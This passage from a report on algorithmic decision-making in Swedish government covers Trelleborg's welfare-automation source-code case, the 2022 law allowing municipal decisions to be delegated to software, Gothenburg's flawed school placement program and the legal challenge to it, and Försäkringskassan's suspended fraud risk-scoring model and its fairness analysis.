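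The administrative court of appeal decided in Ramel's favour on 21 February 2020. It treated the code as an official document, like a letter or a report in the municipality's files, and found no secrecy interest that prevented its release. A Danish company had written the software for Trelleborg's specific needs and the municipality now owned it, so the court saw no supplier with a commercial product to protect. It also found that releasing the code would not harm any individual.

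Ownership was important to this reasoning, which limits the ruling's reach. A municipality that licenses a standard product, or an authority that rents a language model, could still argue that disclosure would hurt the supplier. Secrecy can also protect an agency's controls, and Försäkringskassan has refused to disclose a model it uses to look for fraud.

The court's assumption that nobody would be harmed proved wrong. After the ruling, journalists working for AlgorithmWatch and the weekly *Dagens Samhälle* obtained the code too. Trelleborg had passed their request to the Danish company, which sent them the files without anyone checking the contents. The files contained, among the instructions, the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people, who seemed to be residents who had previously been in contact with the municipality about welfare. Some entries concerned home care for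 the elderly.

The data had apparently been in the code since 2017, where subcontractors working on it could also see them. Trelleborg began to investigate how they got there. It also reported the leak, according to a headline listed in J++'s *Algorithm investigations* (2020), the data journalists' record of their own work. The leak is not an argument against the ruling, because the municipality could have removed the names and released the rest, although someone would have had to read the files first.

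### What the code could tell an applicant

The code consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files. Some of the rules seemed old and unused, and the program depended on other software that was not included. AlgorithmWatch found that a patient reader could sketch a general decision tree, but could not be certain what the rules meant without the data the program used. Vinge concluded that having the code changed nothing.

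That is too harsh as a general view, but about right for someone who has just been refused. Suppose the robot refuses a man because it finds no activity plan in operation, although he met his caseworker the week before. The code would at best show him that the robot checks for a plan, not that the field was empty in his case because the caseworker had forgotten to register the plan. He has to learn that from the reasons for the decision or, if they lack detail, from his own file.

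Applicants in Trelleborg got a text message and an email when a decision was ready, and logged in to read it. Help desk staff printed refusals and explained the grounds to people who wanted to appeal. By 2018 the platform could give reasons for a refusal, but in October that year a manager conceded that the municipality needed to be clearer about how the robot decided.

The code is more useful for finding out how the municipality has interpreted the law for all applicants. A specialist might be able to work out from the rules how much a household's income has to change before a caseworker sees the case, or which expenses the program accepts as reasonable. A court or an ombudsman could then compare these findings with the statute. An applicant with three weeks to appeal is unlikely to be able to do this analysis in time.

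Public access may not include the right to test the program with one's own figures, although that would be easier than reading its source code. In 2024 a person asked the administrative court of appeal in Sundsvall to show two programs running on a screen. According to Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen's *HFD 2024 not. 35* (2024), the court concluded that it did not hold the documents in that form, because it had only readable source code and no tool to turn it into a working program. The Supreme Administrative Court dismissed the appeal that June, in Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen's *Mål nr 1485-24* (2024). The outcome could be different for a municipality like Trelleborg, because an authority that runs the software every day has more than the code on file.

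### Delegating a decision to a machine

It was also doubtful whether Trelleborg was allowed to automate these decisions at all, because the Local Government Act did not include software among those to whom a municipal committee could delegate decisions. The elected council of a Swedish municipality leaves many of its decisions to committees of politicians, which decide collectively. Since a committee cannot meet about every application for rent money, the Act lets it delegate decisions to its chair and vice-chairs, a subcommittee, a single member or substitute, or an employee.

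The Local Government Act's rules on who may make decisions took precedence over Section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act, so municipalities could automate every step of a case except the decision.

According to AlgorithmWatch, only Trelleborg and its lawyers read the law differently. The municipality's project leader argued in 2018 that its decisions were not fully automated, because a civil servant was formally accountable for each case and a person had assessed whether the applicant was available for work. This argument is hard to reconcile with the municipality's own reports, which counted 30 percent of digital applications as handled entirely by the robot and called it "an objective decision-maker".

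In 2019 the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions asked the government for a change in the law. The government agreed that municipalities should have the same opportunities as state agencies to automate decisions. In its bill, Regeringen's *Prop. 2021/22:125*, it acknowledged that automated decisions involve no human to delegate to, but it still extended the existing system of delegation to cover them. This made automated decisions possible without a new procedure and kept them compatible with the principles of municipal decision-making.

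The amendment, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2022), took effect on 1 July 2022. Chapter 6, section 37 now lets a committee delegate a particular case or group of cases to "an automated decision function". The older limits in section 38 also apply to machines. A committee may not delegate decisions on the aims and scope of its work, for example, or decisions about individuals that raise questions of principle or are otherwise of greater importance. For automated decisions, the section excludes four further groups:

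- decisions that people can challenge only through the special procedure in which a court reviews their legality
- decisions that nobody may appeal, such as some on residents' parking
- public procurement
- systems in which people choose among approved providers, to which Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023) added authorisation systems from 1 January 2024.

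The exclusions follow from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires suitable safeguards for people subject to automated decisions. The government relied on the Administrative Procedure Act for these safeguards, chiefly the rights to see the file, to be heard, to have errors corrected and to appeal. Where that Act does not fully apply, or there is no ordinary appeal, the government considered the safeguards insufficient or at least uncertain.

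Social assistance is not among the exclusions, but not every decision about it is suitable for automation. The bill states that the duty to give reasons limits what a committee may automate, because the reasons must be clear and individual. Special statutes can also presuppose a human investigator, and the inquiry behind the bill gave examples from social services. The government thought automation most suitable where clear rules govern an approval and the applicant has supplied all the information. Approving an unchanged monthly application comes close to that description, unlike refusing assistance because the applicant has not tried hard enough to find work.

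Under the amendment, the committee is responsible for what the software decides. Before delegating, it must make sure the system can follow the law, and afterwards it must monitor the results. It can take back a case or end the delegation at any time. The committee was already responsible for decisions it delegated to employees, but the official who made the decision could also answer for it personally. When the decision is automated, only the politicians on the committee can answer for it, and they have probably never seen the case.

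SSR opposed the bill. It wanted a way to show the logic of automated decisions in understandable form, and rules on when artificial intelligence was unsuitable. The parliamentary ombudsman supported the reform but expected difficult choices about which cases to automate. The ombudsman was also among those who wanted more insight into the systems, for instance through access to source code. The government replied that transparency concerned the whole public sector and did not belong in a bill on municipal decisions. An inquiry into public access and AI returned to the subject in 2026.

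The amending act does not validate decisions that municipalities automated before July 2022, so it did not change the legal status of those from Trelleborg's first five years of automation. Other municipalities were keen to start. Sundsvall, in the north, had aimed to make its first automated decision on the day the law changed, according to Sundsvalls kommun's *Snabbare och bättre service med automatiserade beslut* (2022). The municipality planned to automate only cases with clear rules. Staff who want to automate a type of case first check it against section 38, following Sundsvalls kommun's *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande*.

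### What caseworkers still judge

Trelleborg automated mainly so that staff could spend less time on documents and more on people. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found some evidence that this happened. Caseworkers had more time for activity plans, expert opinions and appeals, and many could concentrate on helping clients find work. The number of staff who processed applications fell from eleven to three. Municipal reports also showed more people becoming self-supporting, but Trelleborg introduced the robot as part of a larger employment programme, and nobody has separated the robot's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

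These findings come from eleven interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers, and from the municipality's own documents. Everyone who said that the time had gone to clients had either introduced the system or worked in it. The researchers interviewed no applicants, so it is unknown whether clients noticed any improvement.

The same interviews show that caseworkers' role as decision-makers had shrunk. They still had formal responsibility for the final decision but felt relieved of some of it. One caseworker welcomed being able to follow the rules without having to face applicants who might be disappointed, angry or threatening. That probably makes decisions more uniform, but it also removes a chance for applicants to explain something the form does not cover.

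Lupita Svensson, a researcher in social work at Lund University, regards the change as more fundamental. For *Tekniken är den enkla biten* (2019), Svensson spent a year studying robots in social assistance with SSR, which was a party to the dispute. Svensson told AlgorithmWatch that the law had originally given social workers wide room to assess each person, and that turning it into code makes individual assessment impossible to maintain. But Svensson also said that decisions had been moving towards general rules for twenty years. If so, the robot did not start the shift, but it makes the shift harder to reverse, because a caseworker can depart from a habit more easily than from a program.

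Municipalities told Svensson that their robots followed the social workers' own procedures. Trelleborg's film of a caseworker at work is an example. Svensson objected that a robot built this way also copies whatever norms and prejudices the procedures contain. One caseworker's unjustified habit would then affect every applicant whose case the robot decides.

How much judgement remains, and who exercises it, depends on how a municipality organises the work. In another small municipality with automated decisions, caseworkers concentrated on applications while job coaches met the clients. One caseworker there estimated that each of them handled 150 to 170 households, compared with perhaps 30 elsewhere. Caseworkers in the municipality where they credited the reduced paperwork instead of the robot did get more time with clients, but managers wanted them to see every client once a month. Some caseworkers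 would have preferred to decide for themselves who needed a meeting.

The strongest protest came from Kungsbacka, where 12 of 16 social workers left their jobs after the municipality introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, though some later returned. The social workers doubted that full automation was legal, but they had no experience of it in Kungsbacka, which had still not fully automated any decisions by early 2020. They also objected to moving financial aid from social services to the employment department, because they feared that staff focused on getting parents into work would miss problems affecting the children. Trelleborg's robot would not have detected such problems either, because it stopped for changes in the information it received, and a child can be in difficulty while the family's rent and income stay the same.

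## Gothenburg's school placement algorithm

On 30 April 2020, Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, published school placements for about 12,000 children. In earlier years, officials worked these out in spreadsheets, but this time the school administration used a program, without telling the parents. Some children could see a school from their kitchen window but got a place elsewhere. About a hundred from Majorna, in the city centre, got places across the river and would have to travel by tram, bus and boat.

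One of the parents was Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg. She sued the city and lost, and later described the case in a chapter of Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025). Most of what is known about the lawsuit comes from her account.

### Two ways to measure distance

Under the Education Act, a municipality must place a child at the school the parents ask for, unless this would override another child's legitimate claim to a school near home. It may also refuse if the placement would cause significant organisational or financial difficulties. According to Kronblad, case law requires a municipality that ranks children by distance to use the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's rules required this too, but the program measured straight-line distance. It also gave too little weight to the parents' wishes.

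Suppose North School and South School stand on opposite banks of a river and each have one place left. Alva lives on the south bank, directly across from North School, and Bo lives on the north bank, directly across from South School. The nearest bridge is some distance away.

| Child | Measure | To North School | To South School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alva, south bank | Straight line | 0.8 km | 1.5 km |
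| Alva, south bank | Walking route | 5.8 km | 1.7 km |
| Bo, north bank | Straight line | 1.5 km | 0.8 km |
| Bo, north bank | Walking route | 1.7 km | 8.8 km |

A program that minimises straight-line distance sends Alva to North School and Bo to South School, so both have to cross the river. A program that minimises walking distance keeps both on their own side. If each family had asked for the school on its own bank, the city would not have needed to measure distances, because the children were not competing for the same place.

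Such errors spread through the placements of thousands of children. A child sent across the river takes a place from a child who lives there. That child then has to go elsewhere and may displace a third.

The allocation might have been unlawful even if the distances had been correct. When too many children applied to a school in 2020, Gothenburg gave priority to those who lived nearest. The Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) had already considered such a rule in a case from Lund, *HFD 2015 ref 50* (2015). A boy there lived 2.2 km from the school his parents wanted and 3.2 km from the one he got. Some of the children admitted ahead of him lived 650 metres from the school and would have had 900 metres to the other one. The court held that a municipality cannot rely on other children's claim to a school near home merely because they live nearest.

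Gothenburg changed its placement rule in October 2020. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya regler för skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2020) gives priority to the child who would have the longest journey to another school. By that measure, the boy in Lund, who would have had to travel an extra kilometre, would have come before children who would have had to travel an extra 250 metres.

### How many children the error affected

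Thirteen percent of pupils got none of the schools they had asked for, up from 4 percent the year before, according to preliminary figures in Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020). This happened even though parents could now list five schools instead of three. About 875 appealed, and about 2,500 applied to change schools.

Some of these placements were correct, because popular schools fill up every year. The share of pupils who missed out was 5 percent in 2021 (Göteborgs Stad, *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola*, 2021) and 6 percent in 2025 (Göteborgs Stad, *Skolplacering för hösten 2025 klar*, 2025). If 4 to 6 percent is normal, roughly 750 to 950 more pupils than usual missed out in 2020.

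Other estimates are similar in size but count different things. The notice for the Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), where Kronblad spoke, gives a figure of more than 1,000 children placed in the wrong school. In an article for FEPS (2025), the think tank that co-published the book, Kronblad writes that about 700 children had to complete all their lower secondary years in the wrong school.

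The city offered to correct the 450 placements that exceeded its own limit of eight kilometres. The limit applied to years 7 to 9 and was measured along the walking or cycling route. If Alva and Bo were starting year 7, Bo would qualify for a new offer at 8.8 km but Alva would not at 5.8 km, although the same error had sent both across the river.

### What the city auditors found

The city's auditors reported in March 2021. According to Kronblad, they found that the school administration had ignored warnings from head teachers and the software's developers that the program used straight-line distances, and had entered the wrong addresses for some schools.

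The administration made only a few spot checks before it published the placements, partly because it worried that staff might be tempted to alter individual ones. Its rules required a supervisor to see every decision that went against the parents' wishes, but staff did not pass these decisions on, so the person who formally made them had never looked at them.

The worry about tampering had some basis. According to the city's summary, *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020), an outside review found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on caseworkers. The sampled cases did not show that any child had gained a place that way. But the administration could have checked the overall pattern of placements without letting anyone change them. A map of children and their assigned schools would have shown how many had to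 cross the river.

The auditors criticised the elected committee responsible for schools. According to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021), they chose the more serious of their two grades of formal criticism but still recommended discharging the committee from liability.

### Kronblad's lawsuit

Kronblad sued in the Gothenburg Administrative Court in May 2020 (case 6541-20), using legality review, the special procedure for challenging municipal decisions. Under this procedure, a court must annul a decision if it came about unlawfully, if the matter was not the municipality's business, if the wrong body decided, or if the decision otherwise breaks the law. Kronblad wanted a ruling that the code was unlawful, which would invalidate all the placements and force the city to start again. The suit did not request a different school for the son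 whom the program had placed.

Kronblad argued partly that a computer had made the decisions. This alone would have made the placements unlawful, because municipalities could not delegate decisions to software until July 2022. Kronblad also objected that the placements relied on straight-line distances and neglected parents' wishes.

The program itself was the best evidence, and Kronblad asked the city for it in about 20 emails but received neither the algorithm nor a formal refusal. The journalist who requested the source code in Trelleborg was refused and won on appeal, but Kronblad had no refusal to appeal. Kronblad instead collected actual placements and inferred the rules that must have produced them.

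The city replied that the program was only a support tool and that it had done its best to follow parents' wishes. According to Kronblad, the city submitted no evidence for either claim. The court did not ask the city for the program. It ruled that Kronblad had to prove that the placements were "made by computer software and not by municipal delegates", and that the analysis of outcomes was not enough.

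A similar list had helped the parents in Lund, who gave the first court other pupils' addresses and distances to both schools. The court relied on these because the municipality did not dispute them. Lund also stated which rule it had used. In Gothenburg, however, the two sides disagreed about whether officials had made the decisions. A list of results can show that a program probably measured straight-line distances, but not whether an official considered the output before adopting it.

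The audit later undermined the city's defence by finding that the responsible official had not seen the placements. The lawsuit concerned Swedish municipal law. EU law has its own test for when decision support counts as a decision.

Kronblad appealed, arguing that the court should have investigated further and shifted the burden of proof. The administrative court of appeal refused leave, and in December 2020 Kronblad turned to the Supreme Administrative Court. The auditors published their report while the case was pending there, and Kronblad submitted it as new evidence. The court still refused leave without giving reasons, which it is not obliged to provide, and no court ever examined whether the program was lawful.

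Kronblad writes that municipalities may now let software make final decisions on school placements, but this is doubtful for many refusals. The 2022 amendment excludes decisions that people can challenge only through legality review. According to the Lund ruling, that is the only way to challenge a refusal based on another child's claim to a nearby school.

### Why individual appeals did not correct the allocation

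Parents who appeal have to choose the right route. If the municipality cites another child's claim, they need legality review. If it cites organisational or financial difficulties, they go to the Board of Appeal for Education, a national body. The Supreme Administrative Court called this split unfortunate because the two grounds are closely related.

A court victory may also come too late. The parents in Lund won in two courts, but the municipality appealed again. By the time the Supreme Administrative Court ruled in September 2015, the school year in question had been over for more than a year, and the court closed the case.

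Two families later won appeals against Gothenburg's school placements, both decided on 17 June 2024. In Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg's *Mål nr 3602-24* (2024) and *Mål nr 3393-24* (2024), the city had given both families the same standard reason, that another child had a legitimate claim to a school near home. In court, the city explained that it had first placed children with "guaranteed places", meaning those with no more than one school within the distance limit. The city's own rules gave priority to children with an older sibling at the school and did not allow guaranteed places to come first. Both children had an older sibling there, so the court annulled both placements.

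The mother in the second case also asked the court to place her daughter at a particular school. The court dismissed this request because in legality review it can only annul a decision, not replace it.

The city had admitted 21 children to one of the schools and four to the other because they had guaranteed places. The court rejected this criterion but annulled only the two placements before it, so the rulings did not help any other families who lost a place for the same reason and did not appeal.

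In 2020, Gothenburg reviewed all year 4 pupils who had received an unwanted school too far from home, whether or not their families had appealed, and offered about 70 of them a new school. But it promised that no child would lose a place they wanted to keep. In the example, Alva has the last place at North School, so the school can take Bo only if it finds room for an extra pupil. If Bo moves, a place opens at South School, but the city's distance limit gives it no reason to offer that place to Alva.

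Correcting the error fully would have required a new allocation with the right distances and proper weight for parents' wishes. In the original allocation, 78 percent of children had received their first choice, and a new one would have cost some children places they were happy with. In the Lund case, the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions argued that annulling one placement affects other pupils' rights, and that a municipality should not have to move one child to make room for another. A new allocation would have been disruptive in May 2020, but the children had not yet started at their new schools. By the time the auditors reported, they had been there for most of a school year.

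### Who should have to prove what

Kronblad proposes that authorities bear the burden of proof in cases about algorithms, and that courts be able to review the code as well as individual decisions. The city could have shown the court its program and any record of who had approved the placements. A parent knows only the family's address, school preferences and placement, and has to compare results with other families even to suspect a systematic error. If the complainant must prove the case, an authority can benefit from withholding the evidence.

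The courts already have some room to do what Kronblad wants. In *Mål nr 126-10*, the Supreme Administrative Court (then called Regeringsrätten) held that the complainant in a legality review must normally show that the decision is unlawful, but that the burden can pass to the municipality. Depending on the type of decision and the objections, the municipality must be able to show what it based the decision on. The Gothenburg court repeated this in both of its 2024 rulings. Neither ruling depended on it, because the city had disclosed its criterion and did not dispute that the siblings attended the schools. Under this rule, Kronblad's case could have gone differently without a new statute, though a statute would leave less to each court's discretion.

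One objection to completely reversing the burden of proof is that it would depart from the general principle that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen restated this principle in 2024, when it confirmed that an authority reclaiming money must prove that the conditions for doing so are met. A full reversal could also force a municipality to defend thousands of placements because one parent alleged an error. A narrower rule would avoid this by requiring the complainant first to produce signs of an error, such as a list of children sent across the river. The authority would then have to produce its program and records. It might need to withhold some details, since justifying one child's placement can involve other children's addresses and circumstances.

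Shifting the burden of proof would not solve the problem of the remedy. If the city had failed to prove that officials made the decisions, the court would have had reason to annul the whole allocation, including the placements of children who had got the school they wanted. Judges might hesitate to do that in the middle of a school year, whoever had the burden.

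## Fraud risk scores at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency

Försäkringskassan used a fraud model to pick out claims for temporary parental benefit for checking. The benefit compensates parents who stay home from work with a sick child. Parents whose claims were picked out usually did not know that the model existed, whereas the parents in Gothenburg could see which school their child had got. The agency's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018) puts payments of this benefit at just over six billion kronor a year.

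A separate, rule-based system has decided many of these claims since 2005. The fraud model estimated which claims were likely to be wrong, so staff could check those first.

### From score to investigation

The agency used statistical profiling based on supervised machine learning to give new claims a risk score. Försäkringskassan (2025) reported to the government that most of its risk profiles select people for checks after payment, but that it also checks claims for temporary parental benefit before paying. The agency refused to disclose which facts about a parent or a claim raised the score.

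According to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024), ordinary caseworkers investigated claims with lower scores and allowed for honest mistakes, while claims with the highest scores went to a control department that handles suspected crime. Its investigators could go through a parent's social media accounts, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours. Payments were late during the investigations, and Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes parents who had no money for essentials.

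The agency told Computer Weekly that the system flagged applications rather than individuals, and that a flag did not automatically lead to an investigation (*Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*). It has refused to say how many people the models flagged.

### Why selection came without reasons

Suppose a mother claims three days' benefit for looking after her son, and the claim gets a high score. An investigator contacts the preschool, which confirms that the boy was absent, and she gets her money a few weeks late. The agency has granted everything she asked for, so she has nothing to appeal.

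If the preschool had recorded the boy as present, the agency would have refused the claim and cited the attendance record. That would satisfy section 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act, because the record, not the score, decided the case. Either way, the claimant learns the reason for the outcome but not why the agency checked her. The duty to give reasons applies to decisions, and selecting a claim for checking is only a step towards one.

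The agency also checks claims at random and follows up tips from the public, and few people would expect a letter explaining each check. But a model applies the same pattern to every claim, so if it selects too many people from one group, it does so throughout the scheme, and no parent can see this from her own case.

Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, uses a broader concept of a decision when it looks for discrimination. Its *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), an audit of seven agencies including Försäkringskassan, counts control measures as decisions about individuals. It also points out that people may find it hard to notice and report discrimination. David Nolan of Amnesty made a similar point about the fraud model, asking how people could challenge an automated process they were unlikely to know about.

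### How the journalists got the data

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, first asked the agency about its risk scores in October 2021. Over the next three years, its reporters sent dozens of requests and went to court twice. The agency refused nearly all the requests. As a test, the reporters asked for information that the agency had already published in its annual reports. The agency refused that too, saying the information was confidential.

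They got the data from the Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate, which had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that, as then designed, it did not meet the requirement of equal treatment. Försäkringskassan rejected the analysis as flawed. The inspectorate still had the dataset behind its report and released it, although Försäkringskassan had refused to. Under the right of public access, a supervisory authority that holds a copy of an agency's data can release it even when the agency has refused.

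The newsroom analysed the data with the daily newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and published the results in November 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* explains the method. The dataset recorded whether the agency found a mistake in the claims of 6,129 people it investigated in 2017. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases are essential because they show how often each group made mistakes when no model chose whom to check.

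### What the fairness tests measure

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, and some are incompatible. In an invented example of such a conflict, two groups each submit 1,000 claims, and 200 claims in each group contain a mistake. The model flags 120 claims from Group A, 80 of which contain a mistake, and 60 from Group B, 40 of which contain a mistake.

| Measure | What it compares between groups | Group A | Group B |
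|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all claims that the model flags | 12% | 6% |
| False positive rate | Share of correct claims that it flags | 5% | 2.5% |
| False negative rate | Share of wrong claims that it misses | 60% | 80% |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged claims that are wrong | 67% | 67% |
| Equal burden | Group's share of wrong claims, then its share of flags | 50%, 67% | 50%, 33% |

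The inspectorate had used a variant of equal burden. It compared a group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found. In the example, Group A has half of all the wrong claims but two thirds of those the model finds.

The hypothetical model passes only the predictive parity test. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but the model flags twice as many claims in Group A. A parent in Group A who has done everything right is twice as likely to be investigated, while a parent in Group B who has made a mistake is more likely to go undetected. According to Lighthouse Reports, governments often prefer measures of how reliable the flags are, such as predictive parity, while civil rights groups tend to look at who is investigated.

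### Whom the model selected

The real model treated the groups differently on every measure. The table shows how many times more likely the first group in each pair was to be selected, and which group's flags were more often correct.

| Groups compared | All claimants | Claimants without mistakes | Flags more often right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | Men (1.08 times) |
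| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | Foreign background (1.20 times) |
| No degree and degree | Over 3.3 | Over 3 | No degree (1.19 times) |
| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | Over 3 | Below the median (1.09 times) |

A person has a foreign background in these statistics if they, or both their parents, were born abroad.

The result for women is the hardest to defend because they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, and the model was wrong slightly more often when it flagged women than when it flagged men. Selecting so many women therefore did not make the checks more productive.

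The agency has a better argument for flagging the other three groups more often. When investigators followed up flags, they found mistakes more often among people with a foreign background, people without a degree and low earners. If the agency's only aim were to find as many mistakes as possible per check, it could defend selecting more people from these groups. But they made up a larger share of the flags than of the mistakes in the random sample. Graduates, higher earners and people with a Swedish background who had made mistakes were more likely to go undetected. The dispute is therefore about whether efficient checks justify a heavier burden on people who have claimed correctly.

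About 978,000 people applied for the benefit in 2017. If the dataset includes everyone the model selected, as the analysis assumed, the model selected roughly one applicant in 190. The ratios therefore compare small risks of being selected, although the consequences could be serious for those parents who were.

The dataset has other limits. It is from 2017, and the agency refused to release newer figures. It does not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Because the journalists received a separate table for each characteristic, they could not examine combinations such as women with a foreign background. Without access to the model, they also could not say what caused the differences.

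The differences were not necessarily unlawful. Swedish law prohibits discrimination in social insurance on grounds such as sex and ethnicity, but not income or education. People selected too often because they earn little have to rely on the constitution's general requirement of equality and objectivity. Unequal figures for women or people with a foreign background do not prove unlawful discrimination, because the agency may have an acceptable reason for them. It would have to show what it gained by having the model select these groups so often, which it has not done publicly.

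### The agency's own fairness test

After the inspectorate's report, Försäkringskassan designed a procedure for checking its models. The agency first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The model fails this test if the second share is at least double or at most half the first, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. Only if the model fails, the agency compares the group's share of those selected with its share of the mistakes found. If these differ by more than ten percentage points, the model fails again and the legal department decides whether the agency can use it anyway.

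These limits allow large differences between groups. Suppose a group makes up a quarter of all applicants and the model flags its members two and a half times as often as everyone else. The group receives about 45 percent of the flags, which is less than double its share of applicants, so the result is within the limit and the agency looks no further. Men made up 44 percent of the real random sample. Their share of those selected could fall almost to 22 percent without breaching the limit, and the agency would then be investigating three and a half times as many women as men.

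When the journalists applied the procedure to the 2017 data, people with higher education were the only group that failed the first step, because the model selected so few of them. Every group passed the second step, so the agency could have used the model without changes. The agency confirmed that it uses the procedure but refused to disclose any results.

### Does it matter if an official decides?

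Anders Viseth, the agency's head of analytics, did not dispute the journalists' figures. He said the agency did not consider being selected a disadvantage, since staff assessed each case individually and treated everyone fairly. He also said the models were among the most accurate the agency had, and that it had to use its resources cost-effectively. The agency added that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether the system had flagged them or not, that the system complied fully with Swedish law, and that banks and insurers also used risk-based controls.

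An official's review protects parents against losing money because of a score alone. If the investigator finds that the child was ill, the claim should succeed. But the review cannot undo the delay and intrusion that came before it. It also doesn't catch the wrong claims that the model misses, because no investigator sees them, so two parents can make the same mistake and only the one in the group the model selects more often has to repay the money.

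The official may not start from a neutral position, because claims with very high scores went to a department that investigates suspected crime. The agency itself warned in its 2025 report that people tend to follow a system's output uncritically, especially when they do not understand the system. It could not convincingly explain why it needed a fairness procedure if selection disadvantaged nobody, and said only that it had considered one appropriate.

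The claim that the models are more accurate than random selection is plausible, and a benefit agency has good reason to concentrate its checks where mistakes are likely. But a model can be more accurate overall and still select women more often and with less success, as this one did.

### Secrecy and case 7804-23

The agency's main argument for secrecy is that people could avoid detection if they knew how the system worked. This is a strong argument for withholding the input variables and the score that triggers a check. If parents knew that claiming more than a certain number of days attracted attention, the dishonest ones would claim fewer days.

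The argument for secrecy is much weaker for results by sex or background. A parent cannot change her country of birth to avoid a check, and the inspectorate published such results in 2018. The agency declined to explain how newer results would help anyone cheat. It could also give a general explanation of a model while keeping the details secret. Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) describes how the agency compares sickness benefit payments with the wages that employers report.

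The agency told Computer Weekly that the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm had upheld its position in case 7804-23, which supports its right to keep details of the system secret. Trelleborg lost its case over source code partly because the court saw no secrecy interest in it, whereas an authority that looks for fraud has an obvious interest in secrecy. But a court hearing an appeal about access to documents decides only whether someone may read them, not whether the model treats people equally or whether the agency has a legal basis for profiling them.

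The agency also justified both the controls and the secrecy by the scale of the fraud. It estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor a year in temporary parental benefit, 800 million of it because parents cheated. The evidence for the second figure is weak. Caseworkers checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent of them. The agency then classified every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating whether the parent had acted intentionally. By that definition, almost a quarter of the applications with errors were fraudulent, but the share falls to just over 6 percent if the threshold is four days.

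Few cases end in a conviction. In 2022, the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These numbers suggest that the agency should be careful about treating a high score as a sign of crime, but since intent is hard to prove, they do not show that cheating is rare.

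### How the model came to an end

On 27 November 2024, Amnesty, which had reviewed the journalists' method, called on the agency to stop using the system immediately. It argued that there was enough evidence to suggest a violation of the right to equality, even though the agency's secrecy made it hard to say how the EU's AI Act would classify the system. Amnesty had criticised fraud controls in Danish welfare two weeks earlier.

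In January 2025, the member of parliament Isabell Mixter asked whether the government would act (Mixter, 2025, *Försäkringskassans användning av AI*). She mentioned that the agency's former data protection officer had warned in 2020 that it had no legal basis for profiling people. The minister, Tenje, replied that she assumed the agency applied the law correctly, and that anyone who felt discriminated against could complain to the Equality Ombudsman (Tenje, 2025, *Svar på fråga 2024/25:728 av Isabell Mixter (V) Försäkringskassans användning av AI*). The option to complain is of little use to a parent who does not know that a model selected her. Riksrevisionen later found that no complaint to the ombudsman about ethnic discrimination in decisions had led to consequences for any of the seven agencies it audited.

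The data protection authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), wrote to the agency on 19 June 2025, citing the Lighthouse article. In the letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked what personal data the agency used to select parents for checks, how many people this affected and whether the agency had assessed the risks to them. IMY planned to ask more precise questions about legality later. It could have reprimanded the agency, ordered changes or imposed a fine.

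The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November because the processing IMY had meant to examine had stopped. Withdrawing the model removed the risk for future applicants, but the data protection officer's objection remained unanswered after more than a decade of scoring. Parents whom the agency had already investigated learned nothing about their own cases.

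In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency gave two reasons for suspending the model. It wanted to assess whether the model complied with the AI Act, and it now received data from employers about when parents were absent, which it expected to be fairly accurate. Such data should also make checks easier to explain. A parent can confirm or dispute a statement such as "Your employer reported that you were at work on Tuesday", and the agency can cite the same fact if it refuses the claim.

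### The risk profiles that remain

The agency still uses other risk profiles. Since October 2025, it has used a rule-based profile to select sickness benefit cases to compare with the wages reported to the Tax Agency. Staff then review the cases that seem most worth investigating. Wages for the same period may mean that the person could work more than the agency had assumed, or received a payment that should have reduced the benefit. The agency stresses that this points to a possible wrong payment and does not mean that anything is wrong. The government asked the agency to consider whether it needed more profiles for sickness benefit and to report back by 2 November 2026.

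Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) also describes a pilot project to find the small group, 8 percent, that the agency estimated accounted for 80 percent of deliberate wrongful payments. The project combined a selection profile with network analysis. The selected cases led to more repayment demands and a higher share of police reports than ordinary controls did. The report does not break down the people selected by sex or background. According to the report, the AI Act's ban on social scoring limits which data the agency may use in risk profiles.

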